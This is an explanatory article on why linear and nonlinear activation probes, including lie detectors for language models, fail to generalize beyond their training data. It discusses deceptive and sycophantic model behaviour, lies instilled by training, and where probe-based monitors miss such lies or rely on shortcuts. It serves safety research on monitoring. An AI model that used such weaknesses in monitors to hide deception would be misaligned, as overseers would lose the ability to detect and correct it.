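# Why probes for internal concepts fail to generalize despite complete access to activations

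## What a probe is and what it means for one to generalize

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to predict some property of the text the model is reading or writing, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a reply is a lie. Training changes the classifier but not the model. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model already computes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that its probes matched language-model monitors with about a millionth of the computation. Probes also use internal activity that a reader of the finished text can't see, and people who work on AI safety hope to use them to catch a model that deceives its users.

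A probe generalizes if it stays accurate on data unlike its training data. Some probes do, but others are nearly perfect on data similar to their training data and little better than guessing on other data, even though they take the model's activations as input.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each token's list in turn, drawing on the tokens that came before, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list of numbers at a given layer and token is called an activation. OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model used in early work on truth probes, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. These numbers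 are unlabeled, so if the model represents truth somewhere among them, a researcher has to find out where and in what form.

### Building a probe

Building a probe starts with labelled examples. For a deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, took 306 true facts and placed each one in two conversations. The conversations differed only in the system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, which described the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. They cut the last five words off each fact so the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.

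The next choice is which activations to read. Bajwa and Poesio tried all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They repeatedly trained probes on part of the data and tested them on the rest, and kept layer 12 because it was the earliest to separate the two kinds of conversation perfectly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used the middle layer and read the last token of the reply's content. A probe can also average over all the tokens. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling tokens for a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, and the three that took every token into account did best. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), Bajwa and Poesio found the reverse, because their sycophantic and candid replies differed mostly in the final word. They also excluded the system prompt's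 tokens from what the deception probe read, because the prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive" and a probe could score perfectly by detecting that word alone.

The commonest classifier is a linear one. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write it as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant:

s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

Here z is the activation, D is the number of entries in z, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score s into a probability. For example, if the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, −2) and the constant is 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the probability is 0.69.

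Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method, which needs no fitting, subtracts the average activation of the honest examples from the average activation of the deceptive ones. If the deceptive average is (3, 1) and the honest average is (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), and the probe ignores the second coordinate because it is the same in both averages. Both methods produce a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's score measures how far a new activation lies along it. The builder then picks a threshold above which the probe flags an example, and tests the probe on examples not used in training.

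### Early probes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represented words in earlier language software. The word "probe" and the use of linear classifiers come mainly from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network to take readings without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the error of a linear probe fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Layer by layer, the network was transforming its input so that a weighted sum could identify the class.

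Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied the method to the truth of statements. They expected activations to carry a signal of truth because predicting text well requires it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the text is likely to go on to call the idea an old misconception, while after the true version it is more likely to move on to other planets. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and trained a non-linear probe, a small neural network, on the activations for five topics at a time. On the sixth it reached an average accuracy of 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. Later researchers showed that such classifiers fail even on negated sentences. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes and the 2026 audit experiment described below both start from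 Azaria and Mitchell's sentences.

### Scores and thresholds

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 replies, 100 of them lies, and a probe flags 80 of the lies and 90 of the 900 honest replies. Its true-positive rate, the share of lies it catches, is 80/100 = 0.80. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest replies it wrongly flags, is 90/900 = 0.10. Its plain accuracy is 0.89, slightly below the 0.90 that a detector would get by never flagging anything. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, which gives the probe (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85 and the detector that never flags anything 0.50. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports median balanced accuracies for three detectors of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt called for and 0.50 to 0.65 on lies instilled by training.

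Unlike all of these figures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. If two lies score 9 and 4 and two honest replies score 5 and 2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with a high AUROC may still be useless at the strict thresholds a monitor needs. McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data quite unlike their training set, yet the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, such a probe would correctly flag 430 conversations out of a million and wrongly flag almost 10,000. They therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, followed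 by a monitor that uses more compute.

Scores can also drift. Add 10 to every score in the small example above and the AUROC stays at 0.75, but every reply now clears a threshold of 4.5. Azaria and Mitchell found something similar when they tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier for layer 28 was right 64% of the time. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, 0.88, accuracy on the rest was 71%. Part of what looked like lost information was a misplaced threshold. But fixing it took labelled examples from the new setting, which a monitor for an unfamiliar kind of deception will not have.

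### New data and the model's own text

An in-distribution test uses examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 in distribution. On role-play scenarios, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.706.

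Out-of-distribution test sets differ from the training data to varying degrees, so the label alone indicates little about how hard a test was. The best of the same probes scored 0.992 on a different outside dataset. In that dataset, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers were word for word the same, and only the system prompt made one of them deceptive. In the role-play set, the answers themselves differed. Azaria and Mitchell described their held-out topics as out-of-distribution, although they had generated the sentences for five of the six topics in the same way, from tables of facts.

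Text is on-policy if the probed model produced it, and off-policy if it came from a person or another model. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that activations may differ between the two, since generating a lie is a different process from reading one. Off-policy data is far easier to collect, so many probes are trained on it and then used on the model's own output. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, the best layer on their ready-made sentences, dropped from 71% accuracy on those to 60% on sentences that OPT had written. The one for layer 28 barely moved, from 65% to 64%. The generated sentences were also looser, and some were hard to call true or false: the judges marked as false a claim that Lima gets an hour of sunshine a day, which holds in winter. Even so, the layer that was best on the ready-made sentences was not the best on OPT's own.

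### Why complete access might seem to be enough

At any one layer, a model's activations for all the tokens so far determine the probabilities of the next token. Across all layers, they determine everything the model goes on to write, apart from the random sampling of each token. If a model is about to give a false answer where it would otherwise have given a true one, the difference must be somewhere in those activations. A probe can read the equivalent of a whole brain recorded without noise, while a lie detector for humans measures only pulse and sweat. It is natural to expect more of this access to improve detection.

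Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested that expectation directly. They trained probes on four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using the models' replies when asked whether a statement was true, under a system prompt that asked for either honesty or deception. They varied how much of the model the probe received, from the text of the reply alone, to the probabilities of its words, to activations from more and more layers. Then they tried the same probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In one, the model denies knowing an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In a third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

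With full access and the most training data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar lies and 0.67 on the new ones. For lies in which the model switches its answer, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. On those lies, the probes did best with the word probabilities and got slightly worse as Goyal and colleagues added activations. More training examples also lowered scores on the new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues tentatively suggest that the richer input let the probes fit more closely to the one kind of lie they were trained on.

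The probes received a compressed version of the activations (averaged over the reply and reduced to 256 numbers per layer), so the compression may have discarded whatever the unfamiliar lies had in common with the familiar ones. Cooney and colleagues also found labeling errors in the harm-pressure data, the source of two of the three new kinds of lies, and these errors may explain part of the drop. Even with these reservations, it is still surprising that extra access sometimes hurt performance.

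### Four claims about a concept in a model

When people say that a concept is "in" the activations, they can mean any of four things: the information is present, a given probe can extract it, that probe still extracts it on new data, or the model itself uses it. Much of what seems strange about probes failing to generalize comes from confusing these claims.

**Presence** is the easiest to satisfy. It means that knowing the activation would reduce uncertainty about the label for an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. By a standard result of information theory, processing a signal can never add information to it, so whatever an activation reveals about the label was already in the model's input text. Alain and Bengio illustrate how little use this can be with two versions of a photograph of a lion, an ordinary picture and the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information,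 but only the picture would help a person recognize the danger and escape.

**Extraction** is always relative to a type of probe and a set of examples. A flexible probe may succeed by memorizing its training data. Belinkov describes a check, devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which one trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. In a similar check, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached 86% accuracy on its training data with the true labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones, so it had found some real regularity. But a probe can find a regularity that the model didn't learn. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network with random weights, the error in recognizing handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% over its layers, because the random layers had made the digits easier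 to tell apart.

For a probe to generalize, the rule it found in one dataset must also hold in others. Belinkov notes that a dataset represents its task imperfectly. A perfect in-distribution score shows only that some rule separates the examples the probe was tested on. In one example, someone wrote that they had gone out through the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency". The probe had access to everything the activations held about the stakes, but it was giving weight to something that usually accompanies high stakes.

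**Use by the model** is a causal claim, so testing it requires an intervention. Belinkov reviews experiments in which researchers removed a grammatical property from a model's activations and found that the model's predictions did not necessarily get much worse, even when a probe had easily detected the property. Bajwa and Poesio instead added a probe's direction to the activations and measured how far this shifted the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether an honest transcript was deceptive. On a scale where 1 is the full distance between honest and deceptive transcripts, the difference-of-means direction moved the verdict by 1.53 at the strongest setting and the logistic-regression direction by 0.13. As detectors, with scores averaged over tokens, both had an in-distribution AUROC of 1.000. Two probes can therefore agree on every test example while tracking different things, and the model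 may respond to only one of them. A probe that tracks a side effect of deception can still be useful for monitoring, but only as long as the side effect continues to accompany deception.

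## Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information is a standard measure in information theory of how much one variable reveals about another. It measures presence, the weakest of the four claims, and can be just as high for an activation that no practical probe could read as for one that a simple probe can.

### Mutual information and its ideal reader

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a label, H(Y), is the average of −log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the label that occurs. A reply that is equally likely to be a lie or honest has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is honest 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.08 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after a reader has seen X. Mutual information is the difference:

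I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The reader in this definition has two unusual advantages: exact knowledge of how often each label goes with each input, and time for any calculation, however long. Such a reader has no use for activations, because they can be computed from the text. The rule that processing never adds information, known as the data-processing inequality, holds for any function f:

I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

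*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that the vectors BERT, an early language model, produces for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a label as the sentence does. This assumes that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, which is all but certain when the vectors are long lists of real numbers. The vectors are computed from the sentence, so they cannot add information about the label. They also lose none, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. The argument does not depend on what BERT has learned, so it also applies to a network with random weights, provided the network keeps different sentences apart. Likewise, a deceptive model's activations would have no more mutual information with the label "lie" than the full transcript has.

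The same reasoning led Pimentel and colleagues to reject the common preference for simple probes. Any probe gives only a lower bound on mutual information, so the best estimate comes from the most accurate probe, however complex. They then measured how many bits BERT added about a word's part of speech beyond fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory the gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector also identifies the word. The measured gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61 in English but −0.13 in Turkish, and it was positive in only five of the eleven languages. With a limited number of examples, the probes had failed to find information that was certainly there. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but didn't attempt one.

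### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with an army that has intercepted its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but anyone with an ordinary computer can learn almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the ideal reader with one who must choose from a restricted set of prediction rules.

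They call this set a predictive family and write it V. Each rule f in V takes an input x and returns a probability for every possible label. A rule can also take an empty input, ∅, and predict without any evidence. The family must always allow the reader to ignore the input, which a linear probe does when all its weights are zero. Three definitions follow:

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V achieves

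H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity is V-information, or usable information. It is calculated from log loss, which is 0.32 bits when a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, 1 bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. Suppose half the replies are lies and a linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. Without the activations, the lowest possible average loss is 1 bit, so the activations hold at least 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits of usable information for the linear family. Logistic regression minimizes log loss, so training a linear probe this way estimates H_V(Y|X), the lowest average loss the family can reach using the activations.

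If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For smaller families, it still can't fall below zero, and it is zero when input and label are independent. Unlike mutual information, however, V-information can increase when the input is processed, so it doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. For example, if a message is encrypted with the RSA cipher and the public key is known, the plain and encrypted texts have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation can turn either into the other. But for a family of ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted text has almost no usable information, and the decrypted text has plenty.

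The layers of a neural network can do the same. The error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes fell from layer to layer of an image network. The mutual information between the activations and the image's class can't have risen across those layers, but the information that a linear reader could use did.

Nobody has the exact averages in these definitions, so researchers estimate them from N labelled examples. If every log probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate differs from the true value by no more than

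4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N)

Here R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family could fit pure noise in a sample of that size. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many examples halve the possible error. A more flexible family has a larger R and needs more data for the same precision. In practice, researchers train a model on one part of the data and compute its average loss on the rest, as *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes. With neural networks, training may not find the best rule in the family, so a low estimate can mean either that the family has no good rule or that training missed it.

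### Two bits and a linear probe

A small example shows how a linear probe can miss information completely. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label be a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| a | b | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The truth of a simple sentence depends on two bits. Let a be 1 if the core claim is true, as in "Paris is in France", and let b be 1 if the sentence contains "not". The sentence is true when a XOR b is 1.

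A reader who sees both bits knows the label for certain, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and turns it into a probability. It should give (0,0) and (1,1) low scores and (0,1) and (1,0) high ones, but for any weights, the scores in each pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. Moving a score away from 0 in the right direction therefore moves others by the same total amount in the wrong direction, which raises the log loss more than the improvement lowers it. The probe does best by scoring every input 0, which gives a probability of 0.5 every time. Its loss is then 1 bit per example, the same as guessing without the input, so the usable information is 0 bits.

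With the right threshold, such a probe can still look useful. If it flags every input except (0,0), it is right on three of the four inputs, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights.

Now give the probe a third input, the product ab. The label equals a + b − 2ab, so the probe can use the score

s = k(a + b − 2ab − ½)

With k = 20, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.99995 on all four inputs, and its loss approaches zero as k grows. The usable information is now 1 bit. The mutual information hasn't changed, because the product can be computed from a and b. The missing bit can become usable if the model computes the product in an extra step or if a nonlinear probe computes it instead.

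### When a nonlinear probe helps

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used linear and nonlinear probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem it had just read. They took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units. One of their models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. More effort made it better at mathematics but made its success harder to predict with a linear probe.

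| Prediction for GPT-OSS-20B | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, majority of five answers correct, low effort (AUROC) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| The same, medium effort (AUROC) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The same, high effort (AUROC) | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Code, at least one of five answers correct, high effort (AUROC) | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success rate on competition maths, high effort (rank correlation) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

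Lugoloobi and colleagues took the gap between 0.64 and 0.76 as a sign that the information was still present, but in a form that a weighted sum couldn't extract. The rest of the table doesn't show the same pattern. A network of this size can closely approximate a linear rule, so with unlimited data it should do at least about as well as one. Its lower scores on code and on success rate are probably due to too little training data, since each of those training sets had only a few hundred problems.

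Even the gap of 0.12 is uncertain. The maths figures average three test sets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved all but two of them (93.3%). The AUROC for that set depends on where the probe ranked those two problems, and a different ranking could move the average by more than 0.12.

A linear probe can also fall short even when the model encodes a concept linearly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

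### One bit in each half

V-information makes extraction precise, but it doesn't measure generalization. To see why, go back to the two bits and split the examples by b.

When b = 0, the label equals a, and a linear probe with the score k(a − ½) gets every example right. When b = 1, the label is the opposite of a, and a linear probe with the score k(½ − a) gets every example right. Each half of the data therefore has 1 bit of usable information, the most a two-valued label allows, but the two halves together have none.

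Suppose a researcher trains the probe on the first half and uses it on the second. Since b never varied in training, putting weight on it could not improve the fit, and the usual penalty on large weights keeps that weight at zero. The probe is then wrong on every example in the second half, with an AUROC of 0. If it gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99, its log loss is 6.6 bits per prediction, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip. This corresponds to training a truth probe on statements without "not" and applying it to statements with "not". The rule for labeling each pair of bits is the same in both halves, and only the mix of inputs has changed, which is called covariate shift.

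V-information does not detect this failure because it is defined using the best rule for each set of data separately. A value of 1 bit in both halves means that each half has a good linear rule, but the two rules can be opposites. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026), which measures whether online shop listings have become easier for AI agents to use, states that the estimate requires the data used to find the best rule and the data used to evaluate it to come from the same distribution. An out-of-distribution test deliberately breaks that assumption.

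Their study also uses pointwise V-information, a version of the measure for single examples. It is the log loss, in bits, of predicting the example's label without the input, minus the log loss of predicting it with the input. If the two labels are equally common and the probe gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the value is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits. If the probe gives it 0.1, the value is 1 − 3.32 = −2.32 bits, and the probe would have done better without the input. As Frey and Ethayarajh note, the same example generally has a different value in a different distribution. For instance, the pair (1,1) has a value of 1 bit among examples with b = 1 and 0 bits in the full set.

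A change of data can also change how much information is available to a probe. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. The studies' true effects varied by an unknown amount, and the best way to weight the studies depended on that amount. Garg probed the models for the total weight the studies should receive and scored the probes by R², the share of variance they explained. On data with noisier studies, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best possible score from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the score from the studies' stated error margins alone rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between these two scores on the original data and 82% on the new data.

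So a lower score on new data doesn't by itself show that the activations have become less informative. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because the data were simulated, but for probes on real language models it has to be estimated. The floor is easier to estimate, and Garg computed one from the input text alone for four well-known probing studies, including one on truth. Some of the original claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

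Conditional V-information applies the same idea of a floor to a single suspected shortcut. It measures how many bits the full input adds for a reader who already has some feature Φ, such as a list of the profanities in the text:

I_V(X→Y | Φ) = H_V(Y|Φ) − H_V(Y|Φ,X)

Zhang and colleagues used this approach to look for flaws in datasets. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text held 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of offensive words alone held 0.563 bits. In SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the full input held 0.969 bits, and the words shared by the two sentences held 0.289 bits on their own. A classifier trained on the tweets could do almost as well as possible by looking for offensive words, but it would then miss hate speech that doesn't contain them. For probes, the approach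 is limited because a researcher has to think of a shortcut before measuring it.

### Control tasks and description length

V-information doesn't specify which family of probes to use, so a powerful probe may still succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag.

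On the real tags, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate and a nonlinear one 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the nonlinear one 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 points and barely lowered the probe's accuracy on the real tags.

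Pimentel and colleagues object that memorization is part of knowing a language, so it makes little sense to choose probes that are bad at it. They also point out that a lookup table with no learned weights would solve the control task about as well as anything could. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a model. The probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Judging probes by control tasks also assumes that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, when the representation may make those labels easy to learn.

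Hewitt and Liang's worry seems more relevant to monitoring, because a probe that has memorized particular words has no basis for classifying text that uses different ones. But a selective probe can also fail if it relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a real pattern in the training data, unlike a random label, so a probe that relies on one can have high selectivity.

Controls aimed at a particular shortcut are more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases,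 with an average AUROC lead of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes were therefore using information beyond position, although they may have relied on other shortcuts.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort behind a probe's accuracy. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In their "online" version, Alice sends a small first batch without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If there are K possible labels and the first batch has t₁ examples, the total length is

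L = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p(label) over all later examples

where p comes from the latest probe. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples makes accurate predictions early, and the total stays short. A second version has Alice send the probe's weights along with the labels, so that a complicated probe costs more.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech test on ELMo's lowest layer with a nonlinear probe, and it was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer represents random tags better than grammar. But the real tags had the shorter description length, at 163 kilobits versus 267 when the message included the probe's weights, and 173 versus 302 with the online method. Ranking the two tasks by description length gave the right order for all ten probe designs tested, while ranking them by accuracy gave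 the right order for only two.

A short description means that the training data contain a strong, simple pattern, but the pattern may not be the intended concept or hold elsewhere. In the half of the two-bit example where b = 0, the rule "copy a" takes only a couple of examples to learn, so its description is about as short as possible, yet the rule is always wrong when b = 1. When a shortcut is simpler than the concept, measures of effort will favour the shortcut.

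Whether an input helps at all can depend on the amount of training data. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) define information for a reader who starts with some beliefs and updates them on a finite set of examples. Their measure can be negative. Suppose x and y are unrelated coin flips, but the reader begins by believing that they match two times in three. Without y, predicting x takes 1 bit. With y, it takes 1.085 bits on average, so y provides −0.085 bits of information. In their experiments, when examples were very scarce, probes using BERT's vectors predicted worse than a baseline that ignored the vectors, because the probes overfitted. With unlimited data, the measure approaches V-information.

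### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply similar ideas to the data from which a model learns. Their reader can run any program that finishes within a time limit T. Among those programs they take the one, P*, that minimizes the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a reader with this much time can find. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that reader. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for a reader with practical computing time, even though a short program produced it. To estimate epiplexity, one can train a neural network and measure the area between its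 loss curve and its final loss. Voita and Titov had used much the same subtraction to separate the bits needed to describe a probe from the bits needed to correct its remaining errors.

Finzi and colleagues hoped to explain why some training data lead to broader abilities than others. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model has taken from its data. The board-first models were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead, a task further from their training. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee out-of-distribution generalization on any particular task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to that task.

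## Why a probe that fits its training data can fail on other data

V-information and epiplexity each describe a single source of data, but a monitor trained on one source has to work on another. The theory of distribution shift covers this case. Most of it is older than probing, but it applies to probes unchanged because a probe is an ordinary classifier.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Test data can differ from a probe's training data in p(x), how often each input x occurs, or in p(y|x), how often each label y goes with that input. In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, had in mind cases such as sample surveys, where the people who answer differ from the population. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. Suppose a model plays a con man in a story,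 and one team of annotators labels the con man's false statements as lies while another team doesn't. The activations are the same for both teams, so no probe can agree with both.

The kind of shift also depends on what information the probe receives. In the two-bit example, a sentence is true when a XOR b is 1, where a is the truth of the core claim and b marks the word "not". If the probe receives both bits, going from sentences without "not" to sentences with it is a covariate shift. If it receives only a, the same change is a concept shift, because a = 1 goes with "true" in the old data and "false" in the new. Full access to activations guards against this, but compressing them can reintroduce the problem. In Goyal and colleagues' compressed activations, for example, replies with different labels may have become nearly indistinguishable.

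### When a change of inputs does no harm

If a probe gives the exact probability of each label for every possible activation, no other rule can do better on the new data under covariate shift. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in the course slides *Lecture 3* and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira.

Take one input for which the correct label is "lie" with probability 0.8. A probe that answers 0.8 has an average log loss of 0.72 bits there, and a probe that answers 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. In general, if p is the true probability and q the probe's, the extra loss at input x is

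the sum over labels y of p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x)/q(y|x)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The total loss is an average over inputs, and covariate shift changes only each input's weight in that average. A rule that minimizes the expected loss at every input therefore minimizes the average under any weights.

The loss of the best rule can still rise, if the new data contain more ambiguous inputs. Garg's noisier simulated studies were a case of this, and it isn't the probe's fault. But if some other rule would do much better on the new data, and the labels still mean the same thing, then (chance errors from a small sample aside) at least one of three things has gone wrong:

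- the probe family is too simple to express the correct rule;
- the training data contain no examples from some region where the new data lie;
- several rules fit the training data equally well, and training produced one that fails elsewhere.

These often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

### Importance weighting

When a probe family is too simple to fit every input, its best fit depends on which inputs are common. Suppose 90% of the training sentences lack "not", 90% of the test sentences contain it, and core claims are true half the time in both sets. Logistic regression on a (whether the core claim is true) and b (whether the sentence contains "not") then learns to give each sentence the same truth value as its core claim, with a confidence of 0.9. It is right on 90% of the training sentences and 10% of the test sentences, and its log loss rises from 0.47 bits to 3.0.

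Shimodaira's remedy is to multiply the loss on each training example by

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

Since p_train(x) times w(x) equals p_test(x), the weighted average over the training data matches the ordinary average over the test data. In the example, sentences without "not" get a weight of 1/9 and sentences with it get a weight of 9. The probe now learns to reverse a and is right on 90% of the test sentences. Shimodaira showed that, with enough data, w(x) is the best choice of weights when the model can't express the correct rule.

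Weighting reduces the effective amount of training data. Out of 1,000 training sentences, the 100 with "not" now carry 90% of the weight. By a standard formula, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the whole set is worth only about 123 equally weighted sentences. The probe is also still a compromise, and it now fails on sentences without "not".

If the probe receives the product ab as a third input, it can learn a rule that is right everywhere, and the weights become unnecessary. More generally, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) write in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that covariate shift matters for fitting a model only when the model is too simple. They add that very flexible models are not an easy solution, because their results vary enormously when data is limited. The model must therefore have the right complexity, but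 cross-validation, the usual way to choose it, is itself biased under covariate shift unless it uses the same weights. Because of this bias, a researcher who picks a probe's layer by unweighted cross-validation gets the layer that suits the training mix.

None of this helps if the training data contain no sentences with "not". The ratio's denominator is then zero, and there are no examples to weight more heavily. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, call this support mismatch. The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. They point out that support mismatch also undermines the definition of concept shift. For an input that never occurs in training, p(y|x) can take any value without contradicting the training distribution, so there is no defined training label to compare a new label with. Two annotators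 could agree on every training example and disagree on every sentence with "not", and the training data would not show which annotator was right.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the best-known limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. Let the source be the setting that supplies the training data, and the target the setting where the classifier has to work. For every classifier h in a family H,

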